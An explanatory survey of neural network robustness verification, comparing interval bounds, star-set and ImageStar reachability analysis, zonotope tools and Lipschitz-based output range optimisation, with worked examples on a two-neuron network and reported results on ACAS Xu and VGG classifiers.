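# Certifying neural networks: reachability analysis, CNN-Cert and maximum resilience compared

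## Neural networks, properties and what a certificate says

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Researchers work on this because engineers want to use networks in aircraft and cars, and because it has been known for more than a decade that an image classifier can change its answer when the image changes too slightly for a person to notice. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change to the image up to a stated size will change the classifier's answer.

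Three approaches to such proofs are reachability analysis, which computes every output a set of inputs can produce; CNN-Cert, which quickly computes lower bounds on how much an input can be perturbed without changing its classification; and maximum-resilience computation, which uses mixed-integer programming to find the largest tolerated perturbation exactly. All three analyze the same kind of function.

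### What a ReLU network computes

A feed-forward network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The output becomes the input to the next layer, and no layer feeds back into an earlier one. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification is done afterwards with those values fixed.

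The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), is the most convenient activation function for proofs. A neuron with weighted sum z outputs z if z is positive, in which case it is called active. Otherwise it outputs 0 and is called inactive. The last layer of a classifier usually has no activation function. It outputs one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the classification is correct as long as the margin is positive.

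A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2

h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)

m = 1 − h1 − h2

It can be seen as a two-class classifier. The correct class always scores 1 and the other scores h1 + h2, so m is the margin. At the input (0, 0), both neurons output 0 and the margin is 1. If x1 and x2 can each move by up to e in either direction, how large can e be before the classification can change?

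### Why testing does not settle it

The obvious thing to do is to try a great many inputs. The trouble is that the box contains infinitely many, and a ReLU network can misbehave in the gaps. Three neurons suffice. The function

(ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − w) + ReLU(x − a − 2w)) / w

is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2w, where it climbs to 1 and comes down again. Someone who evaluates it at a million evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 can get a million zeros if the spike is narrower than a millionth. With more inputs the position gets worse quickly: a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a box around it has 2^784 corners, and even a clean result at every corner would leave the interior open. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, draw the line in the same place: attacks and testing can turn up errors,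 but neither can guarantee that there are none.

### The verification question

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, state the general problem as deciding whether a network maps every input in a set X to an output in a prescribed set Y. The reachable set is the set of all outputs the network produces for inputs in X, so the question is whether the reachable set lies inside Y. A single input from X with an output outside Y is a counterexample, which proves that it does not.

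X can be a large region of inputs, not just a small neighbourhood of one input. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. For this property, X is a whole region of speeds, courses and distances.

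For image classifiers, it is less clear what Y should be. Nobody can write down a formula for the pictures that show a dog, and Bollig (2026) notes in *Verification of Neural Networks* that someone with such a formula would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this problem by comparing the network's answer at one input with its answers at nearby inputs. But robustness alone does not show that the answer is right. If a network classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, a proof of robustness shows only that it classifies nearby pictures the same way.

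Local robustness is the verification question with a particular X and Y. X is the box of half-width e around an input x0 that the network classifies correctly. It contains every input that can be reached from x0 by a perturbation of size at most e, where size is the largest change to any single coordinate (the L-infinity norm). Y is the region in which the margin is positive. With k classes, Y is defined by k − 1 linear inequalities, one for each rival class. A counterexample has to violate at least one of them, so a verifier can search for counterexamples one rival class at a time.

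### Three answers about robustness, and what an attack adds

The least informative result a method can give is a yes or no on whether the classification holds throughout the box at a fixed radius, such as e = 0.1.

The most ambitious goal is to find the robustness radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2019) calls it the minimum distortion. A less ambitious goal is to find a certified radius, which is a proven lower bound on the robustness radius. A certified radius of 0.1 guarantees that no smaller perturbation changes the classification, but larger ones may or may not change it. A small certified radius may mean that the network is fragile or just that the method was crude, and the radius alone is not enough to determine which.

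Bisection finds the other two by repeating the fixed-radius check, with a larger e after each success and a smaller e after each failure. Boopathy and colleagues compute their certified radius this way. Bisection converges to the robustness radius if the check passes exactly when the box is safe, and gives a certified radius if the check sometimes fails on safe boxes.

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the classification. If it finds one, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the robustness radius, because the smallest such perturbation cannot be larger. In the small network, the input (0.6, 0) makes both weighted sums 0.6, so m = 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 and the rival class wins. The robustness radius is therefore at most 0.6, which anyone can check by evaluating the network once. A failed attack proves nothing about the radius, because a better search might have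 succeeded.

Some verifiers fix the radius and bound the smallest margin in the box from above and below in the same way. *E-Globe* (2026) does this and stops as soon as the upper bound turns negative, which yields a counterexample, or the lower bound turns positive, which certifies the box. It can often stop well before the two bounds meet.

### Sound and complete

A method is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers either proven or violated. A certificate requires soundness, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" for every question is sound.

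Most fast methods are sound and incomplete. They replace the reachable set with an over-approximation, which contains every reachable output and possibly some that the network cannot produce. If this larger set fits inside Y, so does the reachable set, and the property holds. If it does not fit, the outputs outside Y may come from real inputs or may be artefacts of the approximation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls the artefact case a false alarm with a spurious counterexample.

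The usual repair is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and bounds each one until all are decided. For a ReLU network, the natural split is on whether a neuron is active or inactive. The neuron is linear in either case, so it needs no approximation. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) presents splitting as the step that recovers completeness. But each split can double the number of cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, which verifiers limit by tightening the bounds after each split and pruning cases that cannot occur.

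The condition "given enough time" in the definition of complete matters in practice. In VNN-COMP, the annual competition of neural network verification tools, each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the scoring: 10 points for a correct proof, 10 for a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong result. One wrong result therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, and a complete tool that runs out of time scores the same as an incomplete one that returns "unknown".

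### Why exact verification is hard, and how much that matters

Complete verification of ReLU networks must decide whether any input in X produces an output in a given forbidden region. With linear constraints on both inputs and outputs, this problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a method that solved every instance in polynomial time would do the same for thousands of other problems for which no such method has been found, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Bollig's notes show that deciding whether the property holds everywhere in X is coNP-complete. A counterexample to the property is quick to check, but no known form of safety proof is always short.

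Katz and colleagues gave a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, but it had gaps. To show that solutions are quick to check, they proposed the violating input itself as the evidence. Sälzer and Lange objected that an input is a list of real numbers, and Katz and colleagues had not shown why a violating one should have a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive neurons as evidence. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU becomes a couple of linear constraints, and what remains is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. With n ReLU neurons there are at most 2^n patterns, so the problem is solvable in polynomial time for any fixed n, and the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than the continuum of inputs.

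For the other half, one shows that a verifier could solve 3SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3) equals 1 if at least one of the three literals is true and 0 if none is. Add these up over k clauses, and the sum reaches k exactly when all the clauses hold. It remains to stop the inputs from taking values between 0 and 1. The gadget that Katz and colleagues built for this purpose did not work: Sälzer and Lange showed that every number from 0 to 1 passes its test. They replaced it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero at 0 and at 1 and nowhere else. (Katz and colleagues repaired their own version too, in a slightly different way.)

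One might hope that real networks escape because they have some simpler shape. The results on restricted shapes are discouraging:

- Sälzer and Lange prove hardness for networks with just one layer and a single output.
- *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) contains a proof that it is already NP-complete to decide whether a two-layer network ever produces a positive output.
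- *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends NP-completeness to networks only four neurons wide, provided that they may be deep.

Verification is somewhat easier when a network has few inputs. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, the number of regions on which the network is linear grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d), and a program can enumerate them all. For fixed d and ℓ this bound is polynomial in n, but the exponent quickly becomes large as d and ℓ grow. Froese and colleagues prove that essentially no algorithm can beat this enumeration in the worst case, under the standard assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time. They also prove that it is NP-hard to approximate a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even roughly tight bounds on every network.

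These hardness results concern the worst case over all networks and properties, so a particular trained network need not be hard to verify. The ACAS Xu prototypes have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows about 2 × 10^90 activation patterns, but Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of them. Many of the ReLUs turned out not to matter during the search. The hardness results also allow for fast methods that are sound but incomplete, since such methods may answer "unknown". Barring a very large surprise in complexity theory, they do rule out a single method that is sound, complete and fast for every network and property.

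### Interval bounds

The sound method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Froese and colleagues call it interval bound propagation and list it among the heuristic methods. Each input xj of a neuron lies between a lower and an upper bound. The weighted sum z reaches its minimum, l, when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. The opposite choice gives the maximum, u. Since ReLU never decreases, the neuron's output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The next layer uses these intervals as its input bounds, and the process repeats up to the output. The method is sound because every true value stays inside its interval at each step. It takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

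In the small network x1 and x2 lie in [−e, e]. The sum x1 + x2 and the difference x1 − x2 both lie in [−2e, 2e], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2e]. The margin is smallest when both are at their largest:

m ≥ 1 − 2e − 2e = 1 − 4e

This is positive for every e below 1/4, so interval bounds certify a radius of 1/4.

At e = 0.3 the interval bound is −0.2, so the method returns "unknown". At e = 0.6 the bound is −1.4 and the result is again "unknown", even though this box contains a real counterexample, the earlier point (0.6, 0).

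The interval bounds are loose because they treat each neuron separately, even though h1 and h2 share their inputs. For h1 to reach 2e, both inputs must equal e, but then x1 − x2 = 0 and h2 is 0, so the two neurons cannot both be at their maximum. In a deep network, this looseness can compound from layer to layer.

### The triangle relaxation

To do better, a method has to keep track of how a neuron's output h depends on its weighted sum z. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active on the whole input set, so h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is inactive on the whole set, so h = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation.

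The graph of ReLU between l and u is a bent line from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and on to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with these three corners, hence the name triangle relaxation. Two of its sides are the inequalities h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which rises by u over a distance of u − l:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

All three inequalities are linear, so a linear program can use them in place of the ReLU. Both neurons of the small network are unstable, with l = −2e and u = 2e, so the upper line is h ≤ z/2 + e. Interval bounds confine the pair (z, h) to a rectangle of area 8e², while the triangle has area 2e². The triangle is still inexact, most of all at the bend, z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to e.

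Many verifiers simplify further and keep only one lower line. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* gives it as h ≥ αz, where the verifier may choose any α between 0 and 1. Every such line lies on or below the ReLU, so the bound remains sound. It is looser than the triangle's two lower sides together, but one line above and one below are much easier to propagate through many layers.

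So far, we know from interval bounds that the small network's robustness radius is at least 1/4, and from a counterexample found by luck that it is at most 0.6. The sharper methods will have to close this gap for the same two neurons.

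## Reachability analysis: computing every output a set of inputs can produce

Reachability analysis passes the input set through the network layer by layer, in a form that tracks how the neurons' values depend on shared inputs. This avoids much of the looseness of interval bounds. The result is either the exact reachable set or an over-approximation that is usually much tighter than a box.

In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argued for computing the reachable set. An engineer who has this set can check any number of requirements on the same inputs against it, whereas Reluplex, the solver of Katz and colleagues, has to start again for each one. In their experiments, computing the set took about 95% of the total time, so each further requirement added little time. If a requirement fails, the exact version of the method returns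 all the failing inputs. Tran and colleagues concede that random simulation will often find a single counterexample quickly, but the complete set is much harder to get, and it can be used to train a more robust network. Researchers can also measure approximations against the exact reachable set.

The argument for computing the whole output set is strongest for a controller with few inputs and many requirements. Someone who only wants to know whether the margin stays positive around one image doesn't need the whole set, and may prefer a method that computes much less.

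### Star sets and affine layers

A star set in n dimensions consists of a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm, and a list of linear inequalities Cα ≤ d on the coefficients α1, …, αm. It contains the points

x = c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, for all α with Cα ≤ d

The input box of the small network is the star with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and inequalities −e ≤ α1 ≤ e and −e ≤ α2 ≤ e. The coefficients α1 and α2 are the two inputs. Any bounded convex polyhedron can be written as a star, so star sets cover all the usual input sets.

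An affine layer multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b. The image of a star is another star, with centre Wc + b and basis vectors Wv1, …, Wvm. The inequalities stay exactly as they were. In the small network, the centre remains at (0, 0) and the basis vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), so

z1 = α1 + α2 and z2 = α1 − α2

The pairs (z1, z2) form a diamond with corners (2e, 0), (0, 2e), (−2e, 0) and (0, −2e). The interval method would have used the square around this diamond.

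It is also easy to cut a star along a plane, because the cut only adds a linear inequality on the coefficients and leaves the centre and basis vectors unchanged. A polyhedron described directly by inequalities on x is much harder to pass through a layer. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, which describes the group's verification tool, attribute this to the heavy computation needed for affine maps and to repeated conversions between a polyhedron's inequalities and its corners. In the 2019 experiments, exact analysis with stars was on average more than 70 times faster than an earlier polyhedron method.

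### The exact ReLU step

The exact algorithm processes a layer one neuron at a time. It first finds the smallest and largest values that the weighted sum z takes on the star. It finds each value by solving a linear program, which optimises a linear function of the coefficients subject to the star's inequalities. If z is never negative, the algorithm leaves the star unchanged. If z is never positive, it replaces the neuron's coordinate with 0 in the centre and in every basis vector.

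If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm cuts the star in two along z = 0. It leaves the half with z ≥ 0 unchanged and, in the other half, again replaces z with 0. Both resulting sets are stars, and their union is exactly the set of outputs of this step. The algorithm then processes the next neuron for each star separately.

Both neurons of the small network are unstable, so the algorithm ends with four stars:

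| z1 = α1 + α2 | z2 = α1 − α2 | h1 | h2 | Margin m | Range of m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | α1 + α2 | α1 − α2 | 1 − 2α1 | 1 − 2e to 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | α1 + α2 | 0 | 1 − α1 − α2 | 1 − 2e to 1 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 0 | α1 − α2 | 1 − α1 + α2 | 1 − 2e to 1 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Together the margins fill the interval [1 − 2e, 1]. The lower end is positive exactly when e is below 1/2, so the robustness radius of the small network is 1/2. The margin is zero at the input (1/2, 0), and just beyond it the network predicts the rival class.

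For a larger box with e = 0.6, adding the inequality m ≤ 0 to each of the same stars gives all the failing inputs. The coefficients are still the original inputs, so the inequalities directly describe a region of the input box. With both neurons active, the failing inputs are those with x1 between 0.5 and 0.6 and x2 between −x1 and x1. With only neuron 1 active, they form a small triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6). With only neuron 2 active, they form its mirror image below the x1 axis, and with neither active there are none. The failures cover about 9% of the box, all near the edge where x1 is largest, and include the counterexample (0.6, 0) from the previous section.

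Tran and colleagues did the same in 2019 for an ACAS Xu network, using a requirement that the network violates. The reachable set consisted of 421 stars, 60 of which contained unsafe outputs. Assembling the complete set of failing inputs from those 60 took less than a second.

### The approximate ReLU step

The approximate algorithm never splits a star. For each unstable neuron, it adds one new coefficient for the neuron's output and the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation. Since z is already linear in the old coefficients, these inequalities are linear in the old and new coefficients, and the result is a single star. After N unstable neurons, an input star with m coefficients and p inequalities has grown to m + N coefficients and p + 3N inequalities.

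In the small network, let α3 stand for h1 and α4 for h2. The new inequalities are

α3 ≥ 0, α3 ≥ α1 + α2, α3 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2 + e

α4 ≥ 0, α4 ≥ α1 − α2, α4 ≤ (α1 − α2)/2 + e

Adding the two upper bounds makes α2 cancel:

α3 + α4 ≤ α1 + 2e ≤ 3e

So the margin is at least 1 − 3e, and the approximate star gives the range [1 − 3e, 1]. This certifies a radius of 1/3, compared with 1/4 for interval bounds and a true radius of 1/2. Interval bounds certify a smaller radius because they do not capture the cancellation of α2. The star's remaining error comes from the triangles. At the input (e, 0) both neurons output e, but the star allows each to output 1.5e.

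### Keeping the work under control

Each unstable neuron can split every existing star in two, so N neurons can produce as many as 2^N stars. Tran and colleagues prove this bound and note that the actual number is usually far smaller. The 421 stars in the ACAS Xu example are a tiny fraction of the bound, but that network has only five inputs, which limits its number of linear regions. An image classifier with hundreds of inputs is not limited in this way.

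Researchers have tried to reduce the computation in several ways, including solving fewer linear programs. Finding exact bounds on a neuron's weighted sum takes two of them, even if the neuron turns out to be stable. *Verification of piecewise deep neural networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) attaches to each star a zonotope that contains it. A zonotope's coefficients vary independently, so its bounds can be found by addition alone, as the centre plus or minus the largest contribution of each basis vector. If these bounds already show that the neuron is stable, the algorithm can skip the linear programs without changing the result.

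For some of the neurons that remain unstable, a relaxed star also uses bounds that are faster to compute. These neurons' triangles are then larger than necessary, so the final set is looser but still sound.

*Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the linear programs of the exact analysis by storing each set's corners and faces. A neuron is unstable if some corners lie above z = 0 and others below it. The method can also trace unsafe outputs back to the inputs that cause them. But a box with d inputs has 2^d corners, so the method works best when only a few inputs vary.

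Parallel processing speeds up the analysis because the stars do not interact, so separate processor cores can handle them. On one ACAS Xu problem in the 2019 paper, the exact algorithm took 790 seconds on one core and 80 seconds on ten, compared with 653 seconds for Reluplex. But ten cores can make the analysis at most about ten times faster, and a few more unstable neurons could cancel that speedup.

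The most effective remedy is to split only where an approximation fails. nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, applies several levels of abstraction on top of star sets and remains complete, according to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for VNN-COMP 2026. In the small network at e = 0.4, the approximate star's lower bound on the margin is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is inconclusive. Suppose we split only neuron 1 and keep the triangle for neuron 2. In the half where neuron 1 is inactive, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.2 and that half is verified. In the other half the bound is still −0.2, but splitting neuron 2 there gives a definite answer. This takes three final stars, while the exact algorithm needs four. The difference is small here, but in a deep network, closing a branch early can avoid an enormous number of later splits.

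*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) presents optimisations that became part of nnenum's exact mode. According to its project page, nnenum was the only tool at VNN-COMP 2020 to verify every ACAS Xu benchmark, each in under ten seconds. NNV follows a similar order in the competition. It first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries a relaxed star, then a tighter approximation with zonotope pre-filtering. It runs the exact algorithm only if these fail and the problem is small enough.

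### Zonotopes, CORA and PyRAT

A zonotope is a star whose coefficients range independently over intervals. The triangle relaxation does not fit this form, because its inequalities tie each new coefficient to the old ones. Zonotope methods instead enclose the graph of the ReLU in a parallelogram. Its upper side is the triangle's upper side, and its lower side is the parallel line through the origin:

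u·z/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

In the small network this becomes z/2 ≤ h ≤ z/2 + e. The parallelogram has area 4e², which is half the area of the interval rectangle and twice that of the triangle. A single new coefficient β between −1 and 1 describes it: h = z/2 + e/2 + β·e/2.

With these parallelograms, the margin lies between 1 − 3e and 1 + e. The lower end depends only on the upper sides, so it is the same as for the approximate star, and zonotopes also certify a radius of 1/3. The upper end is too high because the parallelogram includes negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. This does not affect the certified radius here, but in a deeper network a later layer can multiply these negative values by a positive weight and weaken a lower bound needed for certification.

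The same pattern appears in the 2019 paper's results on MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digit images. Tran and colleagues computed certified radii around one image of a digit, with pixel values normalised. On two networks with one hidden layer, approximate stars and zonotopes certified the same radii, 0.0027 and 0.0034. On a network with five hidden layers and 250 neurons, approximate stars certified 0.0101 and zonotopes 0.0087. The exact algorithm exceeded its one-hour limit on all three networks. On a smaller network with 140 neurons, it certified at least 0.0058 before running out of memory, compared with 0.0048 for the approximate star.

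Zonotopes are fast to compute because they need only matrix arithmetic, not linear programs, and a graphics processor can do this arithmetic for many sets at once. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes. To make up for the looser sets, it splits both inputs and neurons and repeatedly narrows the region of inputs that could still be unsafe.

A simple version of this narrowing already works on the small network. At e = 0.4, the zonotope bound on the margin is −0.2, so the first attempt fails. But the calculation also shows that h1 + h2 is at most x1 + 0.8. The margin can reach zero only if x1 is at least 0.2, so three quarters of the box are already safe. In the remaining quarter, x1 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and both weighted sums lie between −0.2 and 0.8. The upper side of each new parallelogram is h ≤ 0.8(z + 0.2), which gives

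h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.32 ≤ 0.96

The margin is therefore at least 0.04, and the second attempt certifies the whole box. No neuron had to be split.

PyRAT, a French tool from the research institute CEA-List, combines several kinds of zonotope with branch and bound. Its developers report in Ladner and colleagues that it splits the input set for smaller networks and problems, and ReLU neurons for larger networks. This makes sense because cutting a box into small pieces is feasible in five dimensions but not in thousands. In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff instead adjust the precision of the approximation automatically, without splitting the set.

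### ImageStars for convolutional networks

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This is an affine map, so the star method already covers it in principle, but writing the layer as one matrix would make that matrix huge and almost entirely zero. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) instead represents the set as an ImageStar, a star whose centre and basis vectors are images with one or more colour channels. Applying the ordinary convolution to the centre, and the convolution without its bias to each basis image, gives the exact output set. Average pooling and batch normalisation work in much the same way.

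Max-pooling is harder because it replaces each small block of pixels with the largest value in the block, and which pixel is largest may depend on the coefficients. Tran and colleagues give an example of a 2 × 2 block with the values 0, 2, 3 and 4 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2. The largest value is 4 + α if α ≥ −1 and 3 otherwise, so the exact algorithm splits the ImageStar at α = −1. The approximate algorithm instead introduces a new coefficient β for the maximum, with the inequalities β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6, where 6 is the highest value any pixel in the block can take. A block of four pixels can split a star four ways, so max-pooling can multiply the number of stars even faster than a ReLU.

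For large images, even the approximate algorithm is slow. If one linear program takes a hundredth of a second, finding exact ranges for all the pixels of a 224 × 224 image with 32 channels takes about ten hours by the paper's estimate. The algorithm therefore first uses rough bounds to discard most pixels. It can also need a lot of memory, because every unstable neuron adds another basis image. A hundred unstable neurons in the first ReLU layer of the classifier VGG19 would bring the set to about 2.4 gigabytes.

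In 2020, Tran and colleagues tested reachability analysis on very small sets of inputs to VGG16 and VGG19, which each have more than 100 million parameters. They took 20 photographs of bell peppers and ran DeepFool, an attack that finds a small change that makes the network misclassify an image. Each input set was a segment of the straight line from an original photograph to the attacked one. The segment began 96%, 97% or 98% of the way along the line and extended by a further 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the line's length.

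The approximate ImageStar proved that VGG16 still recognised the pepper on 85% of these sets. For VGG19, it proved this for all the sets at 96% and 97% of the attack, and for 95% of those at 98%. But each set varies only one coefficient, over an extremely small range. If the attack changes a pixel by ten grey levels, that pixel varies by one or two millionths of a grey level within the set. The usual definition of local robustness lets all 150,528 colour values vary independently. The experiments show that the method can handle a network of this size, which was an achievement in 2020, but they provide very little evidence of how robust the network is.

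A further test compared the exact and approximate algorithms on a single photograph. Both took about a minute on VGG16. On VGG19, the exact algorithm once took 1,770 seconds where the approximate one took 197. But at 98% of the attack and above, the exact algorithm showed that VGG19 was not robust and produced an image that the network classified as a strawberry, while the approximate algorithm returned "unknown". Tran and colleagues conclude that all the methods they know of, including their own, can handle large networks only when the input set is small.

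The paper's comparison with two rival methods also needs some care, because Tran and colleagues re-implemented both in their own tool. On convolutional MNIST classifiers under a darkening attack, zonotopes proved none of the networks robust on any image. On one network, at the strongest setting, ImageStars proved robustness for 88 of 100 images, while DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that keeps a single lower line for each ReLU, proved it for 38. When Tran and colleagues compared ImageStars with the original zonotope implementation, on a network for small colour photographs, the gap almost vanished. At the largest perturbation, ImageStars proved 46 of 48 images robust and zonotopes 44, and ImageStars took more than three times as long. This second comparison is the fairer test, but the networks and attacked pixels differed, so the two results do not contradict each other.

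Later work has enlarged the input sets. In *StarV*, a 2025 tool paper, Tran, Choi and colleagues store ImageStars as sparse matrices, which use no memory for zeros. They report verifying VGG16 with up to 3,000 attacked pixels on a local computer and claim that no other tool can do this. This is a large step from a single coefficient, although 3,000 pixels are only 6% of the image.

Results on ordinary robustness problems for smaller networks are mixed. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested the latest version of NNV on 30 convolutional problems from an earlier competition. The approximate star proved none of them, found 10 violations, left 14 undecided and timed out on 6. On an eight-layer MNIST network, a relaxed star proved all 25 test images robust to changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. The outcome depends on how many neurons are unstable and how much room the margin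 leaves for error, as well as on the size of the network and the input set.

### ACAS Xu from 2019 to 2026

The ACAS Xu networks suit exact reachability better. Each of the 45 networks has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. In 2019, Tran and colleagues reported results for 17 pairs of network and property, and the property holds in every pair. The exact star algorithm proved all 17, the approximate star 14, their version of DeepPoly 6 and zonotopes 5. Zonotopes took about a tenth of a second or less per problem, the approximate star typically took about six seconds, and the exact algorithm took between 6 seconds and 25 minutes. The exact algorithm was on average 19 times as fast as Reluplex, but it ran on 90 cores, and Reluplex did not use parallel processing.

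The following year, Tran and colleagues tested properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks. Both properties forbid the advice "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where another aircraft is straight ahead. The exact algorithm decided every case and found that, for each property, 42 networks satisfied it and 3 violated it. The approximate star proved 29 of the 42 for property 3 and 32 for property 4, while zonotopes proved 2 and 1. ReluVal, which combines symbolic interval bounds with splitting of the input box, also decided every case. It took 416 seconds for property 3 and 27 seconds for property 4, while exact stars took 1,371 and 470. With so few inputs, splitting the box was evidently the better strategy, but ReluVal does not compute the exact reachable set.

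Tumlin and colleagues tested these two properties again in 2026, with 20 problems for each and a limit of 900 seconds per problem. The relaxed star in their comparison replaces half of the exact bound computations with estimates that take less computation.

| Property | Method | Proven | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 |
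| 3 | Approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Exact star | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 83.99 |
| 4 | Approximate star | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 4 | Relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |

The mean times must exclude timeouts, since nine 900-second runs alone would bring the average over 20 problems to 405 seconds. The violations in the approximate and relaxed rows presumably come from a separate search for counterexamples, because an over-approximation alone cannot prove a violation.

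The number of timeouts is surprising because nine problems at 900 seconds each add up to 8,100 seconds, while the 2020 version dealt with property 3 on all 45 networks in 1,371 seconds. The choice of problems cannot explain this, and the newer machine should have been faster. Differences in the number of cores or in the linear programming software might explain it, but we can't tell from the published figures.

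Relaxation saved about half a second per problem here but lost nearly all the proofs. But on 50 problems about networks trained by reinforcement learning, the exact, approximate and relaxed stars each proved 32. The relaxed star was the fastest, averaging 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.14 for the approximate star and 5.36 for the exact one. How loose the approximation can be before a proof fails depends on the problem and is hard to know in advance.

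The approximate star algorithm proved more cases of property 3 than the exact algorithm did because the exact algorithm ran out of time on some of them. A proof by exact analysis requires every star, since any star not yet computed could contain a counterexample. The approximate algorithm computes only one star, and its errors do not matter if the property holds with some margin. With unlimited time, the exact algorithm would prove every case that the approximate one does, because the exact set lies inside the approximate set. It must therefore have timed out on at least two of the ten problems that the approximate algorithm proved for property 3. The exact algorithm is worth running on the problems that remain unknown after a first approximate pass, which takes less than a second on ACAS Xu.

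## Reachability as an output range found by global optimisation

Star methods compute a set of output vectors. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) instead uses reachability to mean the range of a single number that depends on the outputs, such as the score of one class, over a box of inputs. Because this number varies continuously with the input, it takes every value between its minimum and maximum, so solving two optimisation problems gives the whole range. The paper's tool, DeepGO, solves both by evaluating the network at well-chosen points. Apart from one constant, it needs no information about the weights or activation functions.

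### What the choice of function decides

If the function picks out one output, the interval is that output's range, and finding it is called output range analysis. This is useful for checking controllers. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that might command a car's throttle beyond its rated limits.

To verify safety, Ruan and colleagues use the highest rival score minus the original class's score. This is the negative of the margin, so the classification holds throughout the box if the margin's minimum is positive.

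Reachability analysis also uses the width of the output interval to compare robustness. If two networks are given the same inputs, the one with the narrower interval counts as more robust, and the same test can compare two input sets for one network. But width is a poor measure of safety. A confidence that stays between 45% and 50% has a narrower range than one between 60% and 100%, but only the latter guarantees that the class wins. A network that gives every image the same scores would count as perfectly robust, because its interval has width zero.

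### The Lipschitz constant

Evaluations alone cannot rule out a narrow spike between two sampled points. DeepGO rules it out with a limit on how steep the function can be. Write w(x) for the chosen function at input x. A number K is a Lipschitz constant of w if

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all x and y in the box

The smallest such K is the best Lipschitz constant, and any larger number is also valid. Ruan and colleagues prove that layers with sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax functions have Lipschitz constants. Earlier work had shown this for ReLU and max-pooling layers. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid K for the whole network, though it is often much larger than necessary.

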